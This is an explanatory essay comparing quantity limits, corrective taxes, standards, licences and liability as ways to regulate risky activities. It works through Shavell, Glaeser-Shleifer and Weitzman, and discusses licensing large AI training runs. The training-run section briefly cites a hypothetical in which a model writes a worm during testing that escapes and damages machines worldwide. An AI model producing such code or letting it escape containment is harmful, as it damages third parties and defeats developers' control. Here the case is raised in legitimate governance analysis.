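# Quantity limits or liability after harm: how to regulate risky technologies, and whether liability could replace licences for large AI training runs

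## What are regulators choosing between?

Risk regulation is the use of law to reduce the harm an activity may do to other people. It takes two broad forms. Ex ante regulation sets rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as limits, safety standards and licences. Ex post liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the harm has occurred. The two often apply to the same product. Logue (2016) points out in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* that in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration enforces safety standards for medicines in advance, and state courts apply product liability law afterwards.

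Suppose a pesticide factory beside a town handles a poisonous gas. One batch in 10,000 causes a leak, and a leak does $10 million of harm to the town, so the expected harm is $1,000 a batch. A better seal would cost $300 a batch and cut the chance of a leak to one in 50,000, which would reduce the expected harm to $200 a batch.

A government could impose a corrective tax, a charge on each unit of a harmful activity equal to the harm that unit is expected to cause. The firm would pay $1,000 for every batch made without the seal, whether or not there is a leak. The government could instead set a safety standard, ordering every such factory to fit the seal and fining any that runs without it. It could require a licence, a permission that the firm must obtain before it starts and that officials can refuse or grant on conditions, such as fitting the seal or keeping a minimum distance from the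 nearest houses. Or it could impose a quantity limit, a cap on how much of the activity may take place, which could be 2,000 batches a year or, under a ban, zero.

Liability applies only after gas escapes. Under negligence, the firm pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, so if the seal was in place, the residents bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the firm pays the $10 million however much care it took. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, according to *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a survey by Shavell, the Harvard economist who developed much of this theory.

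### Care and activity

If no law applies, the harm to the town is external, meaning that it falls on outsiders rather than on the firm that decides how to run the factory. The firm skips the seal, because it would pay the $300 while the residents would get the $800 saved. It also makes every profitable batch, including those that earn less than the harm they can be expected to do. Economists call skipping the seal a problem with the level of care, meaning the precautions taken each time, and making too many batches a problem with the level of activity, meaning how often or on what scale the firm operates. A firm that bore all the costs would fit the seal and make only those batches that earn more than $500, the price of the seal plus the remaining $200 of harm.

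Negligence and strict liability both lead the firm to fit the seal. In Shavell's notation, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. The best level of care, x\*, minimises x + p(x)h. A strictly liable firm pays both parts of that sum, so it chooses x\* out of self-interest. Under negligence, suppose the court sets the required care at x\*. A firm that spends x\* owes nothing, while a firm that spends less is liable for damages, which makes its expected total cost higher. The firm therefore chooses x\* again, provided that the court can work out x\* and observe how much care the firm took. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to do either, because it only has to establish the harm.

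Strict liability and negligence lead firms to choose different levels of activity. Let b(z) be the firm's benefit from activity level z. Society is best served if the firm expands until the benefit of one more unit, b′(z), falls to x\* + p(x\*)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. Strict liability leads it to stop there. Under negligence a careful firm never pays for the remaining harm, so it expands until b′(z) = x\*. Once the pesticide firm has fitted its seal, it makes every batch that earns more than $300, including those that earn less than the $500 they cost in care and expected harm. The excess activity grows with p(x\*)h. Negligence therefore does almost as well as strict liability for activities that good practice makes nearly safe, but much worse for those that stay dangerous even when firms are careful.

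*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) developed this distinction and illustrated it with drivers. A careful driver who will owe nothing to an injured pedestrian considers only the pleasure of the trip, and may drive on a whim. Careful taxi firms likewise set fares that leave out the cost of accidents, so their customers take too many rides. A court could in principle ask whether a trip was worth making, but it would need to know a lot about the driver's reasons. In practice, courts define negligence almost entirely by how much care someone took.

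Strict liability also weakens victims' incentives, because people who expect full compensation have less reason to keep out of the way. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm leads both injurers and victims to the right level of activity. This problem matters more when cars hit pedestrians than when a gas cloud covers a town, because the town's residents can do little to avoid the harm.

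Rules made in advance also differ in how they affect care and activity. A safety standard governs care, and affects activity only by making each batch more expensive. A cap limits activity without making firms more careful. A tax encourages care only if firms that take precautions pay a lower rate, which requires someone to check. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, models a tax on oil shipments that cannot vary with the precautions on board, either because they would be expensive for officials to verify or because the shipper chooses them after paying. In the model, the tax reduces the number of voyages, but shippers take no precautions, so each voyage is more dangerous than it needs to be.

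### Before or after, price or quantity

Two separate scales sort all these instruments, and arguments about regulation often go astray by running them together.

The first choice is when the law steps in. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) says it can do so before an act, after the act whether or not it causes harm, or only after harm. Officials prevent an act when they refuse a nuclear plant permission to operate, and punish one when they fine a hotel for having no sprinklers, even if there has been no fire. Damages are due only after somebody is harmed. The refusal and the fine are both ex ante regulation, because officials can impose them before any harm occurs.

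Whether regulators act before or after harm determines who has to predict it. To tax the pesticide factory properly, officials must estimate how likely a leak is, how much harm it would do and when, and then discount the result for the years in between. A court that awards damages can measure the harm from a leak that has already happened. Logue counts this as the main strength of acting afterwards, but he adds that the guesswork passes to the firm, which must decide today about a seal based on what a leak might one day cost it. He thinks large commercial firms can often do this better than a government can, but that the owners of a small roadside hotel, who may not know what a sprinkler system is worth, cannot.

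The second scale is price against quantity. A price lets the firm decide whether to carry on and pay, while a quantity limit takes that decision away. Taxes and strict liability are prices. A cap fixes the quantity of the activity, a standard fixes the quantity of care, and a refused licence sets one applicant's activity at zero. Negligence doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the firm pays a price, but only if it takes less care than the court requires.

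| Instrument | When it acts | Price or quantity | Effect on care | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective tax | Before harm | Price | Only if the rate depends on care | Direct |
| Safety standard | Before harm | Quantity of care | Direct | Only through the cost of complying |
| Licence | Before harm | Quantity | Through its conditions | Direct |
| Cap or ban | Before harm | Quantity of activity | None | Direct |
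| Negligence | After harm | Price, owed only for substandard care | Direct | Only through the cost of care |
| Strict liability | After harm | Price | Direct | Direct |

Real schemes can combine both ends of the second scale. Logue's example is cap-and-trade, in which officials fix the total quantity of pollution and let firms buy and sell shares of it, so that a market sets the price of those shares.

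### What economists advise and what governments do

Economists largely agree that regulating by price is better than regulating by quantity. Galle (2015) writes in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* that many scholars think government should make prices reflect the full social costs and benefits of a decision and then let the market work. Their main reason is that setting a price takes less information. An official who orders the pesticide factory to fit a particular seal has to know what the seal costs, how well it works, and whether a different chemical or a smaller output would do the job more cheaply. An official who sets a tax needs to know only the harm, and the firm, which knows its own plant, finds the cheapest remedy. Even the harm can be hard to estimate, however. The case for prices is also weaker where one precaution suits nearly everybody. Logue accepts orders to fit seat belts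 in cars, bans on a few products such as metal-tipped lawn darts, and licences for doctors and structural engineers.

Scholars disagree about when the law should act. Galle saw a consensus forming in favour of acting after harm and argued against it. Logue, whom Galle counted as part of that consensus, replied that there was no such consensus, only an argument that liability has advantages under certain conditions. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* argues that timing would make no difference in a world of perfect information, rational actors and complete credit or insurance markets. In that world, a firm certain to owe $10 million after a leak would behave exactly like a firm that paid the expected cost in advance. So economists' usual preference for taxes and liability is basically a preference for prices, and it does not settle whether the law should charge them before or after harm.

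Economists have urged governments to use corrective taxes, above all against pollution, since the work of A. C. Pigou in the early twentieth century, but Shavell's 2010 paper notes that governments make little use of them. Liability is used far more, including for oil spills, crane accidents and car collisions. Limits and standards are also common. In *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) list fishing rules, zoning restrictions, pollution controls and "blue laws", which forbid some kinds of trade on Sundays, as cases where governments cap or ban an activity they could have taxed. In *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) adds building codes and rules for food processing, vehicles, schools and terms of employment, and observes that such regulation is extensive in all rich and middle-income countries.

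This is a puzzle for followers of Ronald Coase, who believe that private contracts deal with most external harm and injury suits with most of the rest. A common answer is that industries capture their regulators and use the rules to keep out competitors. Shleifer finds this hard to square with how heavily the richest and most democratic countries regulate, and how well they seem to live under it. He blames the courts instead. Where lawsuits are expensive, unpredictable or biased, contracts and damages don't work as the theory expects, and rules set in advance may work better. The 2001 paper has a narrower explanation, that breaking a limit is cheaper to detect and prove than dodging a tax.

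That last argument compares a cap with a tax, which both act before harm, so it concerns only the second scale. Liability differs from a cap on both scales, and the difference in timing changes what an enforcer has to find. An untaxed batch of pesticide leaves no trace outside the factory's books, but people who have been poisoned know that something has happened. Shavell's 2008 survey lists what victims know among liability's chief advantages. When harm is slow or hard to trace, however, victims may know no more than a tax inspector. Even if limits beat taxes, then, it takes a further argument, about how harm comes to light and who can prove it, to show that limits beat liability.

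### Training runs

Some legislators now want to license large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. A language model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computers feed it text, compare its predictions with what comes next, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, over and over. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For models that use all their parameters on every piece of text, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would thus need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity in use. For example,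 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, would perform roughly the same number of operations. A developer has to plan most of these quantities before training starts, so regulators could use compute to decide which runs need a licence.

The case for requiring permission in advance is that a lot could go wrong before anyone sues. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a licensing regime in which companies would need approval before developing or deploying systems especially likely to threaten national security. They worry that competition will make frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, less cautious. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model writes a computer worm during testing, and the worm escapes and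 damages machines around the world before the company has released anything. Bills before the US Congress in late 2026 would require a licence for the largest training runs. In the terms of the pesticide factory example, such a licence would govern the level of activity as well as care, because officials could refuse the run altogether. This would be difficult to do through negligence law. A court could ask whether the developer tested its model behind adequate barriers, but whether it should have trained the model at all is a question about the level of activity. Shavell gives research and development as an example of conduct that is difficult to fit into a negligence standard.

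## Why cap an activity when a tax could separate its good uses from its bad ones?

If a government put an extra tax on Sunday liquor sales to reduce them, people who badly wanted a bottle that day would pay it, and the rest would shop on Saturday. A ban would stop even the sales that buyers value most. Many governments chose the ban anyway, and Glaeser and Shleifer explain this choice by comparing the work each rule gives an inspector.

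If Sunday sales are taxed, a shopkeeper can record them as Saturday's, perhaps with a bribe to the tax collector, and an inspector has to work through his records to catch him. A ban on Sunday opening is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to drive past to see whether the shop is open, and any passer-by can do the same and call the police. If inspectors find the tax too much trouble to enforce, shops will sell on Sundays without paying it, which may be worse than a ban that stops some harmless sales.

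### The model

Glaeser and Shleifer build this into a model of polluting firms. All the firms do the same amount of harm, but some gain much more from operating than others. Each firm either operates or closes, so a limit is a ban. An enforcer, who may be an official, a neighbour or a competitor, gains A from each conviction and doesn't care whether the firm's output was worth the harm. Proving a violation in court costs c under either the limit or the tax. Finding a breach of the limit costs nothing, but finding an unpaid tax costs K.

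Suppose 100 firms each do harm of 100 if they operate. Thirty of them gain 150 each from operating, and the other seventy gain only 60 each. With no rules, all of them operate, and their combined benefit of 8,700 falls short of the total harm of 10,000, a loss of 13 per firm. An enforced ban closes every firm, so welfare is 0. An enforced tax of 100 closes the seventy low-benefit firms and keeps the other thirty, each of which creates 50 more in benefit than in harm. Welfare is then 15 per firm, averaged over all 100, which is the best possible result.

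Whether the government can get that result depends on the enforcer. Suppose A is 10 and c is 4, so that a conviction nets the enforcer 6 once it has found a violation. The ban is enforceable because finding a violation of it is free. Under the tax, if K is 8, the enforcer won't look for unpaid taxes, since it would spend 8 to gain at most 6. All the firms then operate untaxed, and the tax does no better than having no rules. If K is 3, looking can be worthwhile, and the tax works. If c were 12, a conviction would cost the enforcer more than it was worth, and neither rule would have any effect.

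| Enforcer's gain | Rules that work | Firms that operate | Best welfare per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A below c | Neither | All 100 | −13 |
| A between c and K + c | Limit only | None | 0 |
| A above K + c | Limit and tax | The 30 high-benefit firms, under the tax | 15 |

The tax works even though many firms don't pay it. Let e be the share of operating firms that evade. An enforcer who investigates an operating firm spends K and has a chance e of gaining A − c. If e(A − c) is more than K, every enforcer investigates and evasion becomes unprofitable. If it is less, nobody investigates and firms stop paying the tax. In equilibrium, e(A − c) = K, so e = K/(A − c). With K at 3, half of the thirty firms evade.

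Firms, in turn, must be indifferent between paying the tax of 100 and evading it. If a caught evader is fined 400, this happens when enforcers investigate one firm in four, because the expected fine is then also 100. A low-benefit firm would therefore lose 40 on average by staying open and evading, just as it would by paying, so it closes and the tax sorts the firms correctly.

The working paper calls K/(A − c) the share of firms that pay the tax. This must be a mistake, because an enforcer gains nothing by investigating a firm that has paid, and the paper's indifference condition makes sense only if K/(A − c) is the share that evades. If it were the share that pays, more firms would pay as evasion became harder to detect. The mistake doesn't affect the welfare results, because all thirty high-benefit firms operate whether or not they pay.

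A ban beats having no rules only because of the model's assumption that the industry as a whole does more harm than good. If each firm did harm of 80 instead of 100, the unregulated industry would produce a gain of 7 per firm, and an enforced ban would eliminate that gain. The tax would still be best, but a government that couldn't collect it should leave the industry alone. Low enforcement costs therefore don't justify a ban unless there is also evidence that the activity as a whole does more harm than good.

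The assumption that detecting a breach costs nothing suits a ban much better than a cap above zero. Anyone can see that a shop is open on Sunday, but an inspector checking whether the pesticide factory has made more than 2,000 batches this year must count them, which is the same work that a tax on each batch would require. Glaeser and Shleifer concede that neighbours and competitors can hardly ever tell whether a firm has exceeded its licensed output. Their argument is strongest for limits on things people can see, such as a building's height or the date a boat goes fishing.

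### Neighbours, competitors and rewards

Outsiders do much of the enforcement in Glaeser and Shleifer's examples. Neighbours report buildings that break zoning rules, and rival hunters and fishers report those who hunt or fish out of season. They could not know whether a builder or hunter had paid a tax. The paper therefore suggests that a government with few capable officials might do best to write simple limits and let private parties enforce them.

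The government could instead keep the better rule and pay enforcers more. In the example with K at 8, raising A from 10 to 13 makes the tax enforceable again, although eight in nine of the firms that stay would evade it. A would have to be 20 to cut evasion to half. Governments sometimes raise rewards, for instance by paying whistle-blowers or awarding some plaintiffs triple damages. But Glaeser and Shleifer argue that larger rewards also tempt enforcers to bring bad cases and convict the innocent. A simple limit also lets judges and superiors easily check what the enforcer did.

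Glaeser and Shleifer also admit that limits are crude and that people find ways around them. When Mexico restricted its banks from borrowing abroad, they borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts with Western firms. Glaeser and Shleifer do not think this favours taxes, because a more complicated scheme would probably do even worse where enforcement is poor. That seems right for untaxed sales that nobody records, but it is less convincing for large banks, which already report their accounts to regulators and can afford lawyers to exploit the exact wording of a limit.

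### From unpaid taxes to injuries

Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that their argument covers liability as well as taxes. One of their examples is a ban on bank loans to the bank's own owners, which some countries use instead of making lenders liable for loans that turn out to be fraudulent. But the enforcer in their model looks only for unpaid taxes, so extending the model to liability requires changing what the enforcer looks for.

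A plaintiff must notice an injury, trace it to a defendant and prove that the defendant caused it. Under negligence, the plaintiff must also prove a lack of care. The cost of finding and tracing the harm replaces K, and proving causation makes c larger than it would be for a breach of a limit. The gain A becomes the damages the victims can expect to win. They sue only if those damages exceed the cost of finding, tracing and proving the harm.

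Suppose a sudden leak from the pesticide factory injures 500 households, causing each $20,000 of harm. They smell the gas, fall ill the same night and know where it came from, so they find the harm with almost no effort. A tax inspector would have a much harder time finding unrecorded batches. If proving the case costs $4 million, no household would sue alone, but together they can spend that to recover $10 million.

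Now suppose the factory does the same $10 million of harm through small leaks over fifteen years, and people who live far away also get the illness. To sue, the households would have to notice that the town has too many cases, rule out other causes and find out which of several plants released the gas. If that costs $8 million and proof costs another $4 million, they would spend $12 million to win $10 million, so they don't sue. A ban on such plants within a mile of houses would still work, because anybody can see where a plant is.

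Liability costs less to enforce than a tax, and sometimes less than a ban, when victims notice the harm themselves and know its source. If someone dumps poison into a river at night, no neighbour sees the breach, but the dead fish downstream are hard to miss. A limit costs less to police when the activity is visible and its harm is slow, scattered or easily confused with something else. A limit also lets people complain before anyone is hurt. A neighbour who sees a factory running without a required safety seal can report it that day, even though she has no injury to sue over.

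Shavell's comparison of taxes with liability reduces these difficulties to a single number, p, the probability that victims sue. A firm that expects to do harm y acts as though the harm were only py. Liability therefore lets firms do too much of the harmful activity, but it still makes the more dangerous firms pay more. A tax set at the average harm charges every firm the same, because officials can't see how dangerous each one is. Shavell proves that liability does better when p is above some threshold, and that the tax does better when firms' expected harms are similar enough.

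Suppose the expected harm per voyage is $20,000 for half of all oil tankers and $60,000 for the other half. A tax of $40,000 per voyage overcharges the safer ships and undercharges the more dangerous ones by $20,000. If the value of an extra voyage falls at a constant rate as ships make more voyages, the welfare loss grows with the square of the gap between the charge and the harm. Liability then causes a smaller loss than the tax if victims sue in more than about 55 per cent of cases. If the two groups did $30,000 and $50,000 of harm instead, the tax would be closer to the harm each group does, and victims would have to sue in more than about 76 per cent of cases for liability to cause the smaller loss.

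Shavell concludes that taxes may suit pollution of the air or of large bodies of water, where a tonne does similar harm whoever emits it and victims can rarely prove the source. He expects liability to work better for most other accidents, such as oil spills and crane collapses. In principle, courts could multiply damages to make up for victims who don't sue. If victims sued a quarter of the time, an injurer who did $10 million of harm would owe $40 million when sued. This resembles raising A, and Shavell notes that the larger sum may exceed what the injurer owns.

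### The halibut season

A simple limit can be very expensive even when it is easy to enforce. In the Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska, managers set a total catch and closed the season in time to stay within it. Anyone could see a boat fishing out of season. But the limit didn't stop more boats from joining, and every skipper had a reason to catch fish before the others.

The halibut season lasted about 125 days in 1975 and about 25 in 1980. By the late 1980s, thousands of boats were racing in openings of two or three days. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reports that halibut gear was cheap enough for newcomers to join easily. Seasons got shorter even in years when managers held the total catch steady or raised it, and by the end boats in many areas had only 24 hours at a time to fish. Skippers had bought boats and gear that they couldn't use for halibut for most of the year.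 The race also damaged the quality of the fish, put crews in danger and regularly pushed the catch over the limit, which the rule was meant to prevent.

In 1995 the US government replaced the race with individual fishing quotas, which gave each holder a share of the total catch that they could use at any time in the season or sell. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* describes a season that ran from March to November instead of two or three 24-hour openings. The share of halibut sold fresh more than doubled, prices rose, and deaths and coastguard rescues fell sharply. However, crews got smaller, and the number of quota holders fell from about 5,500 to 4,420 as some sold their quotas to others. This compares one fishery before and after the change, so other causes may explain part of the rise in prices. It is harder to explain the drop in rescues by other causes, because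 the fleet no longer had to catch everything in a day or two.

Individual quotas are still quantity limits, and the total catch remained fixed. The waste came from limiting the total without dividing it up. But dividing it up brings back the work of finding violations, because somebody now has to track each holder's catch instead of just checking the date. The halibut season fits Glaeser and Shleifer's account, but it also shows that a rule can be easy to enforce because it shifts the burden onto everyone else.

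### Limits that pay the firms they restrict

The idea that industries use regulation to keep out competitors is much older. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in the 1970s that firms prefer emission standards to emission taxes because standards keep out competitors and leave existing firms with higher profits.

Suppose ten firms each make 100 units at a cost of $10 a unit and sell them for $10. The government wants total output to fall from 1,000 units to 800, and at that level buyers will pay $13. It could tax each unit $3. The price would rise to $13, the government would collect $2,400, and the firms would earn no profit. Or it could limit each existing firm to 80 units and forbid anyone else to enter. Output and price would be the same as under the tax, but the firms would keep the $2,400, so they would lobby for the limit even if both rules were equally easy to enforce.

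Glaeser and Shleifer object that this can't explain Sunday closing laws or hunting rules, which treat everyone in the market alike. They also doubt that governments limit activities because voters think them immoral, since that would lead to bans, and governments allow some pollution and hunting. For pollution, however, good evidence supports Buchanan and Tullock. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, observe that governments typically set much stricter standards for new sources of pollution than for existing ones. They add that in the few cases where governments adopted market-based instruments, these were nearly always grandfathered permits, which existing polluters receive based on their past emissions. The cost of detecting violations doesn't explain either pattern. An inspector can check a permit just as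 easily if the firm had to buy it at auction.

Voters may also prefer caps for selfish reasons. A person who rarely engages in the harmful activity loses nothing from a cap set above her own use, but she would pay a tax on every unit. In *Regulation versus Taxation*, Alesina and Passarelli (2013) use a voting model to show that a majority may choose a cap where a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose a tax. The majority also sets its rules too strictly when a small part of the population does most of the activity.

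These explanations can all be true of the same rule, but they have different implications for whether the rule is a good one. If a limit exists because breaches are easy to see, replacing it with a tax or liability could make matters worse, whereas if it exists because incumbents lobbied for it, replacing it would mainly cost them money. One can distinguish these cases by asking who was exempted from the rule and whether enforcers could have collected the tax.

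### Uncertainty about costs

In *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Yohe made a different objection to Buchanan and Tullock. They had tried to explain why governments ignore economists' advice, but Yohe argued that the advice itself was not entirely well founded. He drew on then-recent work about regulation under uncertainty, including the article that has shaped the debate since.

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman assumes that the government can enforce whatever it orders. He leaves enforcement to a footnote, where he mentions that it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine but easy to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. A regulator with full knowledge could set either the right price or the right quantity and get the same result. Weitzman's argument is about a regulator who doesn't know what it costs firms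 to comply, and who will therefore get either one somewhat wrong. He asks which error would do less damage.

Let q be the amount of something desirable, such as clean air. B(q) is its benefit to society and C(q) is the cost of producing it. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so B″, the slope of the marginal benefit curve, is negative. Each extra unit also costs more than the one before, so C″, the slope of the marginal cost curve, is positive. The variance σ² measures how far the regulator's estimate of marginal cost is likely to be wrong. Weitzman shows that, for small errors, the expected advantage of a price over a quantity is

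Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

If Δ is positive, the price is better. Since σ² and C″² are positive, the sign depends only on whether marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't appear in the formula because, as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs, it causes the same loss under either instrument.

Suppose a regulator sets a factory's target for removing pollution at the point where it expects the last tonne to cost $100 to remove and bring $100 of benefit. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be $10 higher or $10 lower, so its variance, σ², is 100.

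Suppose first that marginal cost is steep and marginal benefit is nearly flat, with C″ = 4 and B″ = −1. Then Δ is 100 × 3/32, so the price does better by about $9.40. If each tonne costs $10 more to remove than expected, the factory should ideally remove 2 tonnes less than the target. A quantity order keeps it at the target, which wastes $10. A payment of $100 for every tonne removed, or an equal tax on every tonne emitted, leads it to remove 2.5 tonnes less, which is half a tonne from the ideal and wastes only about 60 cents.

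If the slopes are swapped, so that C″ = 1 and B″ = −4, the ideal response to the higher cost is still to remove 2 tonnes less, and the quantity order still wastes $10. But because the cost curve is now so flat, a factory that faces a price of $100 removes 10 tonnes less, which is 8 tonnes too few. The loss is $160, and Δ is −$150. Using a price therefore loses far more in the second case than it gains in the first. Weitzman noticed this asymmetry and thought it would often lead cautious planners to choose quantities.

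Near a sharp threshold of disaster, a small change in quantity makes an enormous difference to the harm, so B″ is a very large negative number and the asymmetry becomes extreme. With B″ at −40 and C″ still at 1, Δ is −$1,950, and it falls without limit as the threshold gets sharper. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines and the military to supply a fixed number each would be inefficient, but announcing a price for flights and getting too few planes would be much worse.

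This is probably the best-known argument for capping a dangerous activity, but it depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. If disaster could begin anywhere between 50 and 150 tonnes of emissions, with every point equally likely, each extra tonne in that range adds the same small chance of disaster. Expected harm then rises steadily, with no sudden jump for a cap to prevent. A cap at 90 tonnes would still reduce the risk, but so would a tax, and Weitzman's reason for preferring the cap would no longer apply.

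In later work, the ranking depends on more than the two slopes. Weitzman found that prices do better when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because their errors partly cancel out and the producers with the lowest costs produce the most. His 2002 study of fisheries, summarised by Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), found that a tax on the catch beats individual quotas when nobody knows how well the fish stock will renew itself. Boats that pay a tax stop when fish become too scarce to be worth chasing, which leaves the desired number in the sea, while a quota lets them keep fishing until they have filled it. *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp, 2025) finds that the choice between a tax and a quota also depends on the number of firms, on how much each knows about its costs, and on whether high costs tend to coincide with high damage.

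### A tax that rises with the harm

Weitzman compares a fixed quantity with a fixed price. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that there is no good reason to fix the price. If the tenth tonne of pollution does more harm than the first, the government can charge more for it, just as it charges higher rates of income tax on higher incomes. The firm looks up its tax in a table and stops polluting when the tax on the next tonne would be more than the firm would save by emitting it.

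This kind of tax loses nothing in the case where a fixed price lost $160. As the factory cuts back on cleaning, each further tonne it emits costs it $4 more than the last, so it stops cutting back after 2 tonnes, where it should. The regulator doesn't have to know the factory's costs. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a quantity limit is itself a very odd tax of this sort, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate above it. Harm seldom follows that pattern, so a different schedule of rates is usually better.

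Kaplow and Shavell make the same argument when the harm is uncertain. The government should then charge the expected harm at each level of pollution. The result won't be perfect, because the actual harm may turn out higher or lower. But no regulator with the same knowledge of the harm could do better, even one who knew the firm's costs exactly. The expected harm already includes the chance of a very large loss, so in their model that chance is no reason to prefer a limit. They think many people favour limits on uncertain dangers because a limit seems to offer more protection against such a loss.

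Weitzman considered a schedule of this kind but set it aside because complicated instructions take a lot of work to draw up and are hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell are right that this is a weak reason when a single firm causes the harm. It is a stronger reason when there are many firms, because the harm from one firm's pollution depends on how much the others emit, and no firm knows the total when it makes its own decision. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that firms would soon learn to predict the rate, much as they predict next week's prices for materials, or that officials could announce a rate and adjust it after each period. The government can also learn about a firm's costs from its response to a tax, but not from its mere compliance with a limit.

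If a disaster can happen only once, nobody can adjust the tax rate afterwards. Kaplow and Shavell also acknowledge that they leave out politics and administrative costs, and the latter are the subject of Glaeser and Shleifer's model. Even a carefully designed tax schedule is useless if the factory can hide its emissions and inspectors don't find it worthwhile to look. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Both favour the tax where the government can collect it, and Glaeser and Shleifer also consider what to do where it can't.

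Kaplow and Shavell's argument also applies to strict liability. A firm that pays for whatever harm it does faces a bill that rises with the harm, including any sudden jump at a threshold, unlike a fixed price in Weitzman's sense. If the pesticide factory knew that storing more than 50 tonnes of gas could turn a local accident into the loss of the whole town, it would have its own reasons to stay below 50 tonnes without a regulator's order. So although a disaster threshold can make a cap much better than a fixed tax, it makes a cap better than strict liability only if the firm expects to escape paying, either because victims can't trace the harm to it or because the damages would be more than it owns.

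## When does liability fail to deter harm?

A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it does has good reason to prevent it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) used four considerations to judge when this expectation fails and when a government should regulate instead: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

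A firm usually knows its own plant better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability. But some risks can only be discovered through research that no single firm would pay for. A manufacturer has little reason to fund a ten-year study of whether low doses of its product cause cancer, because its rivals would get the results for free and its victims could use them in court. A government can do the study once and set a standard for the whole industry.

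Liability deters firms less when the damages would exceed what they own, or when the costs of finding and proving the harm would put victims off suing. Both problems favour regulation, because an inspector can order a factory to fit a seal before anyone falls ill, and the fine for a missing seal can be small enough for a poor firm to pay.

Liability is also usually cheaper to administer, because courts spend nothing until somebody is hurt and sues, while inspectors have to visit every factory, including those that would never have had an accident. This advantage shrinks when accidents are common or when each lawsuit needs years of expert evidence.

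Shavell argued that governments' choices broadly follow these considerations. In an ordinary accident, such as a fall on a neighbour's steps, the people involved understand the danger, the person at fault can usually pay the damages, and the victim knows whom to sue. Governments leave most such accidents to the courts. They regulate much more heavily the serious hazards to health and the environment, which tend to have many victims, slow effects and uncertain causes.

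The four considerations explain actual regulation rather loosely. Two usually favour rules and two favour lawsuits, and none has a fixed weight, so one could defend many mixtures of rules and lawsuits as rational. Inability to pay also seems to explain the wrong cases. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) observe in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that it applies best to small firms, but governments often regulate large corporations with plenty of money and insurance. Some hazards could bankrupt even a large corporation, but many regulated hazards could not.

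### Too poor to pay, or never sued

An injurer is judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages it owes. A disappearing defendant is one that escapes suit because nobody notices, traces or proves the harm. A simple example shows how large either problem has to be before a firm stops taking care.

Suppose an accident would cause harm of 100, and a precaution costing 3 would cut its probability from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The precaution reduces expected harm from 10 to 5, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay in full and is certain to be sued will take it, because its total expected cost falls from 10 to 8.

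A firm with only 40 in assets can lose no more than 40. Its expected damages are 4 without the precaution and 2 with it, so it won't spend 3 on the precaution to save 2. The precaution reduces the firm's expected damages by 5 per cent of its assets, so it is worth its cost of 3 only if the firm has at least 60. For a rich firm that might escape suit, the expected saving is 5 multiplied by its chance of having to pay, so that chance must be at least 60 per cent for the precaution to be worthwhile.

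Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, so the precaution saves it the whole expected bill, which is 10 per cent of its assets, instead of half that bill. Assets of 30 are now enough to make the precaution worthwhile, as is a 30 per cent chance of paying in full. Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that, in general, firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

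This advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that a careless firm can often defend itself by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, half of a careless firm's accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If courts can tell which half, the firm pays only for the others, and its expected liability falls to 5 per cent of its assets. The firm then needs assets of 60 before the precaution is worth buying, as it does under strict liability.

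| Rule | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Assets needed | Chance of paying in full needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10% of assets | 5% of assets | 60 | 60% |
| Negligence | 10% of assets | None | 30 | 30% |
| Negligence, paying only for avoidable accidents | 5% of assets | None | 60 | 60% |

A firm that can't pay in full for the harm it causes also does too much of the activity. With assets of 60 under strict liability, the firm spends 3 on care and expects to pay 3 in damages, so it will operate for any benefit above 6, even though the true cost of operating is 8. Under negligence, a careful firm will operate for any benefit above 3, the cost of its care. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage, partly because the company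 would lose only the $100 million.

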